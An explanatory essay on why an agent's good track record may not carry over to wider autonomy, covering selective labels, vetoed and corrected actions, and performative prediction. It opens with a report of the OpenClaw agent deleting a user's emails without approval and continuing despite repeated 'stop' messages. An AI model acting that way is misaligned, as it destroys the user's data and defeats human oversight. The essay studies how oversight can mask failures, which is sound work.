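# Why an agent's track record can stop applying once it is given more autonomy

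## What does a track record measure, and what changes when an agent gets more autonomy?

A track record is an agent's successes and failures under the conditions in which it has worked so far. An agent is a person or system that acts for someone else, such as a new employee, a self-driving car, a trading program, or an AI agent (a model that takes actions with tools like email or code). People use track records to decide how much freedom to give an agent. But giving it more freedom changes the conditions, and the record still describes the old ones. An incident from February 2026 shows most of the problem and is small enough to follow in detail.

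### The OpenClaw inbox incident

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer and connects to email, calendars and chat accounts. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had tried it for weeks on what Yue called a "toy inbox". It worked well there, suggesting what to archive or delete and touching nothing until Yue approved. Then, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, while the agent was archiving old mail from some other accounts, Yue asked it to check a real personal inbox too. Yue again asked only for suggestions, telling the agent "don't action until I tell you to".

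Willison (2026) describes screenshots that Yue posted on February 23, which show the agent running commands to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a keep list. Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, then typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running the commands. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone, and had to run to the Mac mini and kill the processes there.

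Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but according to the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), it only tried to delete emails. The most specific figure is hundreds of emails trashed or archived, which comes from the agent's own message to Yue afterwards, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

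Yue's explanation is compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and everything the agent reads, including emails, counts towards that limit. According to *Compaction*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the software currently replaces older messages with a summary as a conversation nears the limit, and keeps the recent ones. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer receives the older messages. Yue wrote that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that the instruction to wait for approval was lost during it.

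That is Yue's own diagnosis, and two details complicate it. Yue had earlier gone through the agent's configuration files to delete every "be proactive" instruction, but told a commenter that one might have survived; Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the exchange. Also, when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That reply seems to conflict with the idea that the instruction was lost, but it doesn't refute the diagnosis, because Yue's question had restated the instruction and so put it back in the conversation.

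Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-enacted the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 messages and an instruction like Yue's, and compacted the session once it passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one). The scripted user never approved a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but it deleted messages afterward in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the instruction was missing from the summary.

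The 30% figure is rough because the hundred sessions branched from only 20 summaries, with five phrasings of "keep going" for each. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, but in 47 of those the agent deleted nothing. Restating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it can't confirm what happened on the Mac mini.

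Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue's post drew close to 10 million views. It also drew plenty of mockery. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after weeks of success on the toy inbox. But testing an agent on a small inbox for weeks before giving it access to the real one is roughly what a careful person does. The weeks of good behaviour were real evidence, but if Yue's diagnosis is right, they were evidence about sessions short enough that the instruction stayed in the model's context, and they included no trials of what the agent would do once the instruction was lost.

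### Autonomy, permissions and reviewers

Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person deciding or approving it. A permission is a specific thing the agent is allowed to do or reach, such as deleting files or driving on freeways. Either can change without the other. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, using "agency" for what an agent can reach, and adds that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it.

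A reviewer is a person or system that can stop or correct an agent's action before it takes effect. In the toy inbox, Yue was the reviewer, and the agent had little autonomy even though it had the tools to do damage. One sentence in a chat kept its autonomy low, and nothing in the software prevented it from running the delete command.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades autonomy by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator who starts each action. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent consults when it fails, meets a high-risk step or needs permission. At level 5 the user is an observer who can only read the logs and use an emergency off switch. On this scale Yue set up something like level 4 and ended up at level 5, with an off switch that didn't work from a phone. The agent gained the extra autonomy when the inbox got bigger, without anyone choosing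 to grant it.

### Four quantities behind a failure rate

Call the mix of situations an agent meets, and how often it meets each, the distribution. The rate of harmful failures then depends on the distribution and on what happens within each situation:

$$\text{harmful failures per task} = \sum_{s} p(s)\, e(s)\, u(s)$$

Here $s$ runs over the situations, $p(s)$ is how often situation $s$ arises, $e(s)$ is the chance that the agent errs in it, and $u(s)$ is the chance that nobody stops the error. A track record contains only the failures that somebody noticed, so each term needs one more factor, $n(s)$, the chance that a failure in that situation comes to light:

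$$\text{recorded failures per task} = \sum_{s} p(s)\, e(s)\, u(s)\, n(s)$$

(The formula counts every failure as one failure. A misfiled newsletter and a wiped inbox weigh the same, so a new permission can raise the cost of failures without moving the rate at all.)

Take an agent whose tasks are 95% routine and 5% hard. It errs on 0.5% of the routine tasks and 10% of the hard ones, and a reviewer stops 80% of all errors. Its owner is pleased with the results, removes the reviewer and sends it more difficult work, so that 30% of its tasks are now hard. The agent itself does not change. Per 100,000 tasks:

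| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 95,000 | 70,000 |
| Hard tasks | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Errors on routine tasks | 475 | 350 |
| Errors on hard tasks | 500 | 3,000 |
| Errors the reviewer stops | 780 | 0 |
| Harmful failures | 195 | 3,350 |

The failure rate rises about 17-fold, from 0.195% to 3.35%. Removing the reviewer multiplies the rate by 5, and the harder mix of tasks multiplies it by about another 3.4. Either change alone would have looked tolerable, with a rate of 0.975% without the reviewer or 0.67% with the harder tasks. If people notice half of the new failures, the recorded rate is about 1.7%.

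The old failure rate of 0.195% depended on the task mix and the reviewer as well as the agent. Suppose a second agent errs a fifth as often, on 0.1% of routine tasks and 2% of hard ones, and has always worked without a reviewer. It would also fail 195 times in 100,000 tasks on the old mix. On the harder mix with no reviewer, the second agent would fail 670 times and the first 3,350 times. A reader could have told them apart beforehand from a log of the first agent's 780 errors that the reviewer stopped, but many track records leave out such errors.

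### How more autonomy moves each quantity

The distribution of situations an agent faces usually changes first, because wider permissions exist to let it do things it couldn't do before. People also hand over different work once they trust the agent, as Yue did when moving from a toy inbox to a real one. Sometimes the agent's own actions change the situations it later faces. Researchers study a version of this as performative prediction, in which using a prediction changes the data people judge it on.

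The chance of error can change as well, even with the same model and the same instruction. Wang and colleagues measured how often an instruction survives compaction at different lengths. In one set of tool-using conversations about 90% of instructions survived when the software had 10,000 tokens to condense, and the share fell as conversations grew. With one of the summarisers, instructions placed at the start survived 59% of the time at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. (One could equally treat short and long sessions as separate situations, each with a fixed error rate, and say that the distribution moved. The total comes out the same.)

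Longer chains of unsupervised steps have a similar effect. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy per step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the steps are independent and nobody corrects errors, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. A person who checks every step can catch each error before the next step builds on it. So an agent that gets 95% of single, checked steps right could still fail most 20-step tasks when nobody checks its work.

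An error is more likely to go unstopped once the reviewer leaves, but the risk can also rise while the reviewer is still in place. Someone who has watched weeks of good work may check less carefully. The means of stopping the agent may also not work, and the owner has little occasion to find that out while the agent behaves well. Tom's Hardware reported that commenters told Yue that OpenClaw had a hard-coded stop command, "stop". Yue had typed other things. In version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but both phrases appear in the screenshots.

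Reviewers also complicate the record, because when they block an action, nobody learns what it would have done. This is a case of selective labels, where people learn outcomes only for the cases an earlier decision-maker let through.

More autonomy can make failures either more or less likely to be noticed. An owner who stops reading an agent's work will miss subtle mistakes but will still notice an emptied inbox. The other quantities can also improve. If the owner in the example had kept the reviewer and expanded the agent's permissions only into routine work, so that all of its tasks were routine, the failure rate would have dropped from 0.195% to 0.1%. More autonomy can therefore come with a lower failure rate, but the old record alone isn't enough to predict whether the rate will rise or fall.

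### A wrong record and an expired one

When an agent with a good record fails after gaining autonomy, describing the record as misleading confuses two claims that call for different remedies.

A track record can be wrong about the period it covers because some failures went unrecorded. The remedy is to re-examine the old cases more carefully. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) illustrate how a record could be wrong in this way. They ran several frontier models from earlier in 2026 on long tasks and varied how early compaction began. Among the models that gave usable results, the two with the largest context windows showed no measurable difference in task scores when compaction came earlier and more often.

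One of the benchmarks asks an agent to rebuild a program from scratch and sets three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and about two were missing after ten compactions. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent that loses a rule may not go on to break it, but a track record made up of task scores wouldn't show the loss, and might not show a violation either.

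A record can also be completely accurate but describe conditions that no longer hold. In the worked example, 195 failures is an exact count, and auditing the old cases would not find any more. Yue's case seems similar. The agent apparently did wait for approval in the toy inbox, and nothing in Yue's account suggests that it secretly deleted mail there, so reviewing those weeks again would only have confirmed the record. Yue lacked evidence from a large inbox, and could get it only by trying the agent on one, preferably a copy.

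We can often tell whether a track record was accurate but no longer applies, or was missing failures all along, by asking what would happen if the agent went back to its old tasks, permissions and reviewer. A careful count would find the old failure rate in the first case and a higher one in the second.

Both faults can occur together, and one may hide the other. Suppose that in the example people noticed all 195 of the old failures but notice only half of the 3,350 new ones. The recorded rate rises less than ninefold, although the true rate has risen seventeenfold. If they noticed only about one new failure in 17, the recorded rate would stay at 0.195%, and the owner would have good reason to widen the agent's permissions again.

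## Which failures does a human reviewer keep out of the record?

In the worked example above, we assumed that the reviewer stopped 780 errors. A real log might show only that the reviewer blocked 1,000 actions. Nobody could say how many of them would have gone wrong, because none of them happened. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in courts, hospitals and banks, and bail is the standard example.

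### Bail and selective labels

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge releases the defendant, the court finds out whether they come back for trial and whether they commit another crime in the meantime. If the judge jails the defendant, the court never learns what they would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes how this makes it hard to test an algorithm against the judges. "Labels" is the machine-learning word for outcomes, and here the judges' decisions select which outcomes are observed.

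The released defendants aren't a random sample, since judges let them go because they looked safe. The records therefore give $P(Y \mid X, D=1)$, while the original question was about $P(Y \mid X)$ (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is whatever the database records about the person, and $D=1$ means that the judge's decision let the outcome be seen.

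An obvious remedy is to adjust for the recorded features, using released defendants to stand in for jailed ones with the same age, charge and criminal history. This works if, among people with the same features, the judge's choice is unrelated to the outcome, a condition statisticians call "missing at random". If that condition holds and every kind of case has some chance of release, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, can work out exactly how accuracy trades off against fairness across all possible algorithms.

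But judges see things that databases don't record. Suppose 1,000 defendants share a recorded profile. The judge releases 600 of them, and 60 fail to appear. The adjustment assumes the same 10% rate for the 400 in jail, so it predicts 100 failures if all 1,000 had been released. But the judge may have released the 600 because relatives came to the hearing and promised to bring them back, which the database doesn't record. If half of the 400 would have failed to appear, the true total is 260, but the records would be the same.

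Collecting more records from the same court doesn't help. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a simple example in which people can see the outcomes for only a quarter of a population, and half of those visible outcomes are zeros and half are ones. One predictor always answers "zero" and another always answers "one", so they do equally well on the visible quarter. The first is much better overall if the hidden outcomes are all zeros, and the second is if they are all ones. Even unlimited records from the visible quarter would fit both possibilities.

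Statistical adjustment can fail even when the judge had no information beyond what is in the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that in New Hampshire a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, there are no comparable released defendants whose outcomes could be used to estimate what that kind would do. Similarly, if a reviewer blocks every payment an agent proposes to a new supplier, the agent's record contains no outcomes for such payments.

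### How contraction uses lenient judges

Some judges release more people than others, and Lakkaraju and colleagues turned those differences into a test that they call contraction. It needs a court that assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. With invented numbers, it goes like this:

1. Take two judges who each decided 1,000 cases. The lenient judge released 900 people, of whom 180 failed to appear. The strict judge released 800, of whom 144 failed to appear.
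2. Have the algorithm rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants from riskiest to safest.
3. Remove the riskiest 100, as if the algorithm had jailed them. That leaves 800, the same number that the strict judge released.
4. Count the failures among those 800. If there are 120, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

The algorithm only ever takes people out of the released group, so every outcome it needs is on file, and nobody has to guess what the judges saw. (Strictly, this tests the algorithm together with the lenient judge, because the 100 people whom that judge jailed stay jailed. The algorithm alone might have released some of them.)

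Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the same differences in leniency to study more than 750,000 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. In its simulations, an algorithm could cut failures to appear by about 25% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail about 42% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Contraction alone can't establish either figure, because both policies would release some people whom the judges had jailed, and the simulations had to estimate how those people would have behaved.

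That limit matters more for agents than for courts. Contraction estimates what would happen under a stricter rule, but giving an agent more autonomy means applying a more lenient one, and removing the reviewer means approving everything. The evidence doesn't extend beyond the most lenient reviewer anyone has used.

### Vetoed actions

An agent's reviewer can keep failures out of the record in two ways. If the reviewer vetoes an action, nobody sees its result. The same is true when the safety driver in a self-driving car takes the wheel. If the reviewer corrects an action, for example by fixing a wrong total on an invoice, the result is usually good, and the owner may credit it to the agent. In both cases, the data come from "the very decision system we seek to improve", as *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) says of such data in general.

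Take vetoes first. An agent proposes 1,000 actions. The reviewer vetoes 100 of them, and 9 of the 900 approved actions fail, so the record shows a failure rate of 1%. If the reviewer had let everything through, those 9 failures would still have happened, and the other 100 actions would have added anywhere from 0 to 100 more:

$$\frac{9}{1000} = 0.9\% \;\le\; \text{failure rate without the reviewer} \;\le\; \frac{9+100}{1000} = 10.9\%$$

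The gap between the two ends, ten percentage points, equals the veto rate. Ten thousand more proposals under the same reviewer would make the estimate of each end more precise but would not narrow the gap. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data limit the answer to a range that only an assumption or a new kind of data can narrow.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed a general framework for bounds of this kind. Mansouri's version uses a single number, Γ, to limit how far the odds of an outcome among hidden cases can differ from the odds among visible cases with the same recorded features. If $p$ is the failure rate among the approved actions, the rate among the vetoed ones must lie between

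$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}.$$

Here $p$ is 0.01. If all 1,000 actions look alike on paper, the assumptions give these ranges:

| Assumption about the 100 vetoed actions | How many would have failed | Failure rate without the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100 | 0.9% to 10.9% |
| They fail at least as often as approved ones | 1 to 100 | 1.0% to 10.9% |
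| They fail exactly as often (Γ = 1) | 1 | 1.0% |
| Odds within a factor of 2 (Γ = 2) | 0.5 to 2 | 0.95% to 1.1% |
| Odds within a factor of 10 (Γ = 10) | 0.1 to 9.2 | 0.91% to 1.8% |
| Odds within a factor of 99 (Γ = 99) | 0.01 to 50 | 0.9% to 5.9% |

A factor of 2 implies that at most 2 of the 100 vetoes prevented a failure, so it is a less cautious allowance than it sounds. Few people would keep a reviewer who was right so rarely. Γ must be 99 to allow for a reviewer whose vetoes are right half the time. You can't tell from the agent's record which value is reasonable, and Mansouri says that the choice has to rest on knowledge of the field or on extra outcomes.

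Several reviewers can narrow the range without any such assumption, if the owner assigns proposals to them at random. Suppose one of them vetoes only 20 of 1,000 proposals, and 12 of the 980 approved actions fail. Ignoring sampling error, the failure rate without any reviewer is then between 1.2% and 3.2%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves more generally that the most lenient decision-maker gives the best lower bound. If the owner instead sends the riskiest proposals to the strictest reviewer, the reviewers' results are no longer comparable.

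So far every failure has counted the same. Suppose instead that each of the 9 known failures cost $100, but a vetoed action could have cost up to $10,000. Mansouri's paper is mainly about this kind of case, and measures the risk with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over some worst fraction of cases. For the worst 5% of the 1,000 actions, that average is $18 if every vetoed action would have been harmless, and $10,000 if every one would have failed at full cost. Reviewers presumably try hardest to stop the expensive mistakes, so the record is probably least informative about those.

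An owner can recover some missing outcomes, for instance by running vetoed actions on a copy of the system. Mansouri recommends first revealing the cases where the outcome is most uncertain and would change the loss most, relative to the cost of finding out. Mansouri tested this on loans with known repayments by hiding some outcomes and then revealing a few. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in the recommended order removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty about the worst losses, measured at a fixed cut-off. Revealing the same number at random removed 16%. An owner following this rule would test a vetoed database deletion before a vetoed font change. A random audit removes less of the uncertainty, but it gives an unbiased estimate of how many vetoed actions would have failed.

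Even a wide range can be enough to make a decision. An owner who can tolerate an 11% failure rate doesn't need to know where in the range the true rate lies, but one who needs it below 2% can't remove the reviewer on this evidence. Similarly, Liu and colleagues can sometimes construct an algorithm that outperforms the current one whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be. They also warn that a figure computed only from observed outcomes may misstate a system's accuracy, which matters for compliance because the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate.

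Training a model on the approved cases alone can make the damage worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, which can be pictured as a lender whose applicants would all repay. Nine-tenths of the applicants are of one type and a tenth are of another. The lender's model starts out slightly favouring the smaller group, so the lender lends only to them, and they all repay. Retraining on those loans makes the model favour that group as strongly as its settings allow, so it predicts with as much confidence as it can that the other nine-tenths won't repay. If the outcomes for all applicants had been available, retraining would have removed the preference entirely.

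Their remedy is to assume nearly the worst about each unseen outcome, within limits the lender can justify. They prove that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the one that full data would produce, and in a simulated lending market it nearly matched retraining with every outcome available. An owner who trains an automatic reviewer only on actions that a human approved takes the same risk as the first lender.

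### Corrected actions

A correction leaves more evidence behind than a veto, because two versions of the work exist, at least until somebody discards the first. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, models what happens when people judge the agent by the second. The agent gets a share $\sigma_{\text{raw}}$ of its work right unaided, and a corrector catches and fixes a share $c$ of the errors. The share of work that is right on delivery is then

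$$\sigma_{\text{corr}} = \sigma_{\text{raw}} + c\,(1-\sigma_{\text{raw}}).$$

If a human reviewer catches and fixes 70% of errors, an agent that gets 90% of its work right will have a recorded success rate of 97%. If the agent declines and gets only 70% right, the recorded rate falls to 91%, so a 20-point decline looks like a 6-point one. If the reviewer also becomes more careful and fixes 90% of errors, the recorded rate returns to 97%, even though the agent now makes three times as many errors as it did at first.

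Azevedo calls this masking and measures it by dividing the corrected success rate by the raw one. In the paper's main example, the raw rate is 0.667 and the corrector catches 70% of errors, so the ratio is 1.35. Azevedo takes this to mean that the agent looks 35% more competent than it is. Part of that gap comes from the scoring method. The agent gets 80% of its work right, but its score is lower because the model gradually discards old evidence, which lets the score drift towards zero. Using the true 80% gives a corrected rate of 94% and a ratio of about 1.18. In the paper's simulations of one agent with one corrector, the ratio was about 1.8.

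The effect compounds when agents pass work along a chain. Take five stages, each of which gets 80% right when its input is good, with a corrector after each stage who catches 70% of the errors. In Azevedo's model about 92% of the final output is right. Without the correctors it would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%. (Azevedo also gives a five-stage example in which the ratios multiply to 14.3. Five identical stages couldn't produce that under the paper's own formula, so it must assume that the later stages are weaker.)

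Azevedo advises basing an agent's autonomy on its raw success rate and using the least oversight that still meets a quality target. Under the model, if the agent is right 55% of the time, the corrector catches 65% of errors and the target is 80%, the corrector has to review at least 85% of the output.

Another formula in the paper estimates how long a system can run before a person has to step in, by dividing the margin above the required quality by the rate at which quality is falling. With a margin of 20 points and a decline of one point a week, the estimate is 20 weeks. But if the owner measures the decline on corrected work, and the corrector catches 70% of errors, the decline will look like 0.3 points a week and the estimate will be about 67 weeks.

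Most of this depends on knowing the raw success rate, and the model assumes that raw results go into the log. That's realistic for code, because the owner can run the tests on the first draft. But when a firm sends a client a corrected letter, it can't find out whether the uncorrected version would have lost the client, just as it can't find out what a vetoed action would have done. The formula also assumes that every fix works and that the corrector never spoils good work. The paper's evidence is limited to synthetic simulations and one reconstructed workflow that it calls "semi-real", so it explains how masking would arise but gives little idea of how large the effect is among agents in use.

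### What a log of vetoes can show

One might object that this argument treats vetoes as missing data. Reviewers veto actions for reasons, so a list of 100 vetoes should be some evidence about the agent.

A log of the reviewer's vetoes is enough to identify some failures. If the owner has forbidden the agent to delete files and the agent tries to delete one, the attempt is itself the failure, whatever the result would have been. The log can also show where the reviewer and the agent disagree most. If 90 of the 100 vetoes concern refunds, the owner can keep a reviewer on refunds and look at the rest separately.

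When an action's harm depends on its consequences, though, a reviewer who vetoes it is making a prediction, and people who make such predictions get little feedback. A judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether it was necessary. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of them chose no better than at random. Reviewers may predict the consequences of an agent's actions better than judges predict what people will do, but their vetoes alone can't show that.

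De-Arteaga and colleagues make the best case for trusting refusals. They suggest that when experts almost always refuse a certain kind of case, the refusal should be recorded as though the outcome had confirmed it. They tested this on data from the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The data included only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. In one version, the researchers set the outcomes so that staff were always right about the calls they confidently dismissed. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, but this showed up only when the test included them. In the real data, adding the refusals made almost no difference to measured performance, probably because staff were rarely that certain about dismissing a call.

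The method can pass on what experts know, but it has to assume they are right, because experts who share a misconception will also agree with each other. Trends in the log are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If vetoes fall from 100 to 20 per 1,000 proposals, the agent may have improved, or the reviewer may have stopped reading closely.

The more the owner trusts the reviewer's vetoes, the less the recorded 1% failure rate supports removing the reviewer. If all 100 vetoes were justified, the agent would have failed 10.9% of the time without the reviewer. If half were justified, it would have failed 5.9% of the time. The 1% rate describes the agent on its own only if the vetoed actions were no worse than the approved ones, which would mean that 99 of the 100 vetoes blocked something harmless.

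## How can acting on a record change what the record was about?

Even if the owner in the last example found out how all 100 vetoed actions would have turned out, the complete record could still mislead the owner about next month, because the owner is going to act on it. A low failure rate leads the owner to widen the agent's permissions, which brings different work. Bank lending is the usual example of this problem in the theory, whereas weather forecasting doesn't have it because a forecast doesn't change the rain.

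### A forecast that raises the default rate

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) describe a bank that charges a higher interest rate because it thinks an applicant is likely to default. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative when using it affects the outcome it predicts.

Here is a version with invented numbers. In a group of similar borrowers, 6% would default at the bank's lowest interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts more defaults, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the actual default rate. If the bank predicts a rate $p$, the actual rate is

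$$q(p) = 0.06 + 0.4\,p.$$

The bank starts with records of loans made at the lowest interest rate, so it predicts that 6% of borrowers will default. When it uses that forecast to set rates, 8.4% default. It retrains on the new loans and predicts 8.4%, but then 9.36% default. After several more rounds, the forecast and the actual default rate both settle at 10%. Until then, each forecast matches the loans it was trained on but underestimates defaults on the loans the bank makes using it.

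Perdomo and colleagues write $\theta$ for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using that model. The function $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution map. Ordinary machine learning assumes that it is constant, so that the data stay the same whichever model is in use. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's loss (its penalty for error) on a case $Z$, the performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

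$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces. Retraining on those data just returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which means comparing each model on the data that *it* would produce:

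$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

In the lending example the 10% forecast is stable. Score it by squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, and its average loss is 0.09. The optimal forecast turns out to be 0%. Everyone then gets the lowest interest rate, 6% default, and the average loss is 0.06. The forecast is wrong, but it scores better because there are fewer defaults to get wrong. (Squared error isn't profit, and a real bank might prefer the extra interest.)

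The bank couldn't discover this from its own data, because on the loans made under the 10% forecast, a forecast of 0% would score 0.10, which is worse than 0.09. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. They also distinguish learning (fitting current data better) from steering (changing the data). Switching from 10% to 0% worsens the score by 0.01 through learning but improves it by 0.04 through steering.

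### Why weak feedback settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model under three conditions:

- The data respond gradually. If the parameters move by a distance $d$, the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon d$. (They measure this with the earth mover's distance, which is how much probability has to move, times how far.)
- The loss is smooth, so that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.
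- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upward by at least $\gamma$ everywhere, which gives it one clear minimum and keeps that minimum from moving far when the data change a little.

Together these limit how much one change of model can lead to another:

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\| \le \rho\,\|\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\|, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}.$$

When $\rho$ is below 1, each correction is smaller than the one before, and the process settles. In the lending example, $\rho$ is 0.4, and the forecast rises by 2.4 points, then 0.96, then 0.38. When $\rho$ is above 1, a correction can shift the data by more than the error it was meant to fix, so the next correction has to be larger.

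That outcome isn't inevitable, because $\rho$ describes the worst case. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using real data on 18,357 borrowers and assumed that applicants would adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants adjusted a little and oscillated when they adjusted a lot. A method that takes one small step per round also settled when the adjustments were small, although none of the settings met the theorem's condition for that method.

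### How autonomy changes the tasks

We can replace the model $\theta$ with a level of autonomy $a$, from 0 (a person approves everything) to 1 (nobody approves anything). The owner updates $a$, and the agent itself can stay the same. $\mathcal{D}(a)$ is the mix of tasks and results that follows when the owner grants $a$.

It depends on $a$ partly because people hand over different work as $a$ changes. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites frameworks in which motivation, difficulty, risk and trust together determine what people will delegate. If that's right, more trust should lead people to delegate tasks they had kept back as too hard or risky, and the old record may contain few of those. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An owner who starts a new agent on easy work unintentionally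 produces the same kind of record. First impressions may also last too long. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research in which users carried expectations of an AI system from one task to the next and revised them cautiously.

Wider permissions also let the agent reach new systems. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes assistive settings, where a person makes the decisions, from delegated ones, where the agent modifies code and runs tools itself. A coding agent that only makes suggestions can't run a command on the wrong server, so its clean record is no evidence that it would avoid that mistake once it can run commands.

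Other people adapt too. Perdomo and colleagues note that fraudsters change their methods to get past the fraud detector in use. If an agent pays invoices under $500 without review, somebody will eventually send it a fake one for $490. In trading, the agent's own orders move prices, an effect traders call market impact.

Finally, the agent's earlier actions shape its later ones. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* notes that an agent's output can outlast the session, and that developers, tools and other agents may reuse it. For example, an agent that writes a faulty script on Monday may be working with the script's results for the rest of the week.

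### An owner who adjusts autonomy to the record

Let a single number, $k$, stand for all of these effects. The failure rate is

$$f(a) = 0.01 + k\,a,$$

and after each review the owner sets the next level of autonomy by the rule

$$a_{\text{next}} = 1 - 20\,f(a),$$

kept between 0 and 1. An agent that fails 1% of the time gets 0.8, and one that fails 5% of the time or more gets none. The owner starts by approving everything.

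| Period | Autonomy, $k=0.02$ | Failure rate, $k=0.02$ | Autonomy, $k=0.06$ | Failure rate, $k=0.06$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00% | 0 | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.60% | 0.80 | 5.80% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.96% | 0 | 1.00% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 2.22% | 0.80 | 5.80% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 2.11% | 0 | 1.00% |
| Later | settles at 0.57 | settles at 2.14% | keeps alternating | keeps alternating |

With $k = 0.02$ the owner does reasonably well. The failure rate ends up at more than twice what the first record showed, but the owner keeps reviewing and lowers autonomy to match. An owner who read the first record, granted an autonomy of 0.8 and never reviewed again would have a 2.6% failure rate, and the rule allows an autonomy of only 0.48 at that rate.

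With $k = 0.06$, the owner never settles on a level of autonomy. The agent looks excellent under full supervision, so the owner grants it a lot of autonomy. It then fails often, the owner takes the autonomy away, and the agent looks excellent again. Each of these records is accurate. At an autonomy level of about 0.36, the agent fails 3.2% of the time and the rule leaves autonomy unchanged, but small departures from that level grow. If autonomy starts at 0.37, each correction is 1.2 times the size of the last and in the opposite direction, and after 22 reviews the owner is about to return to the old cycle. Corrections grow this way only when $k$ is above 0.05.

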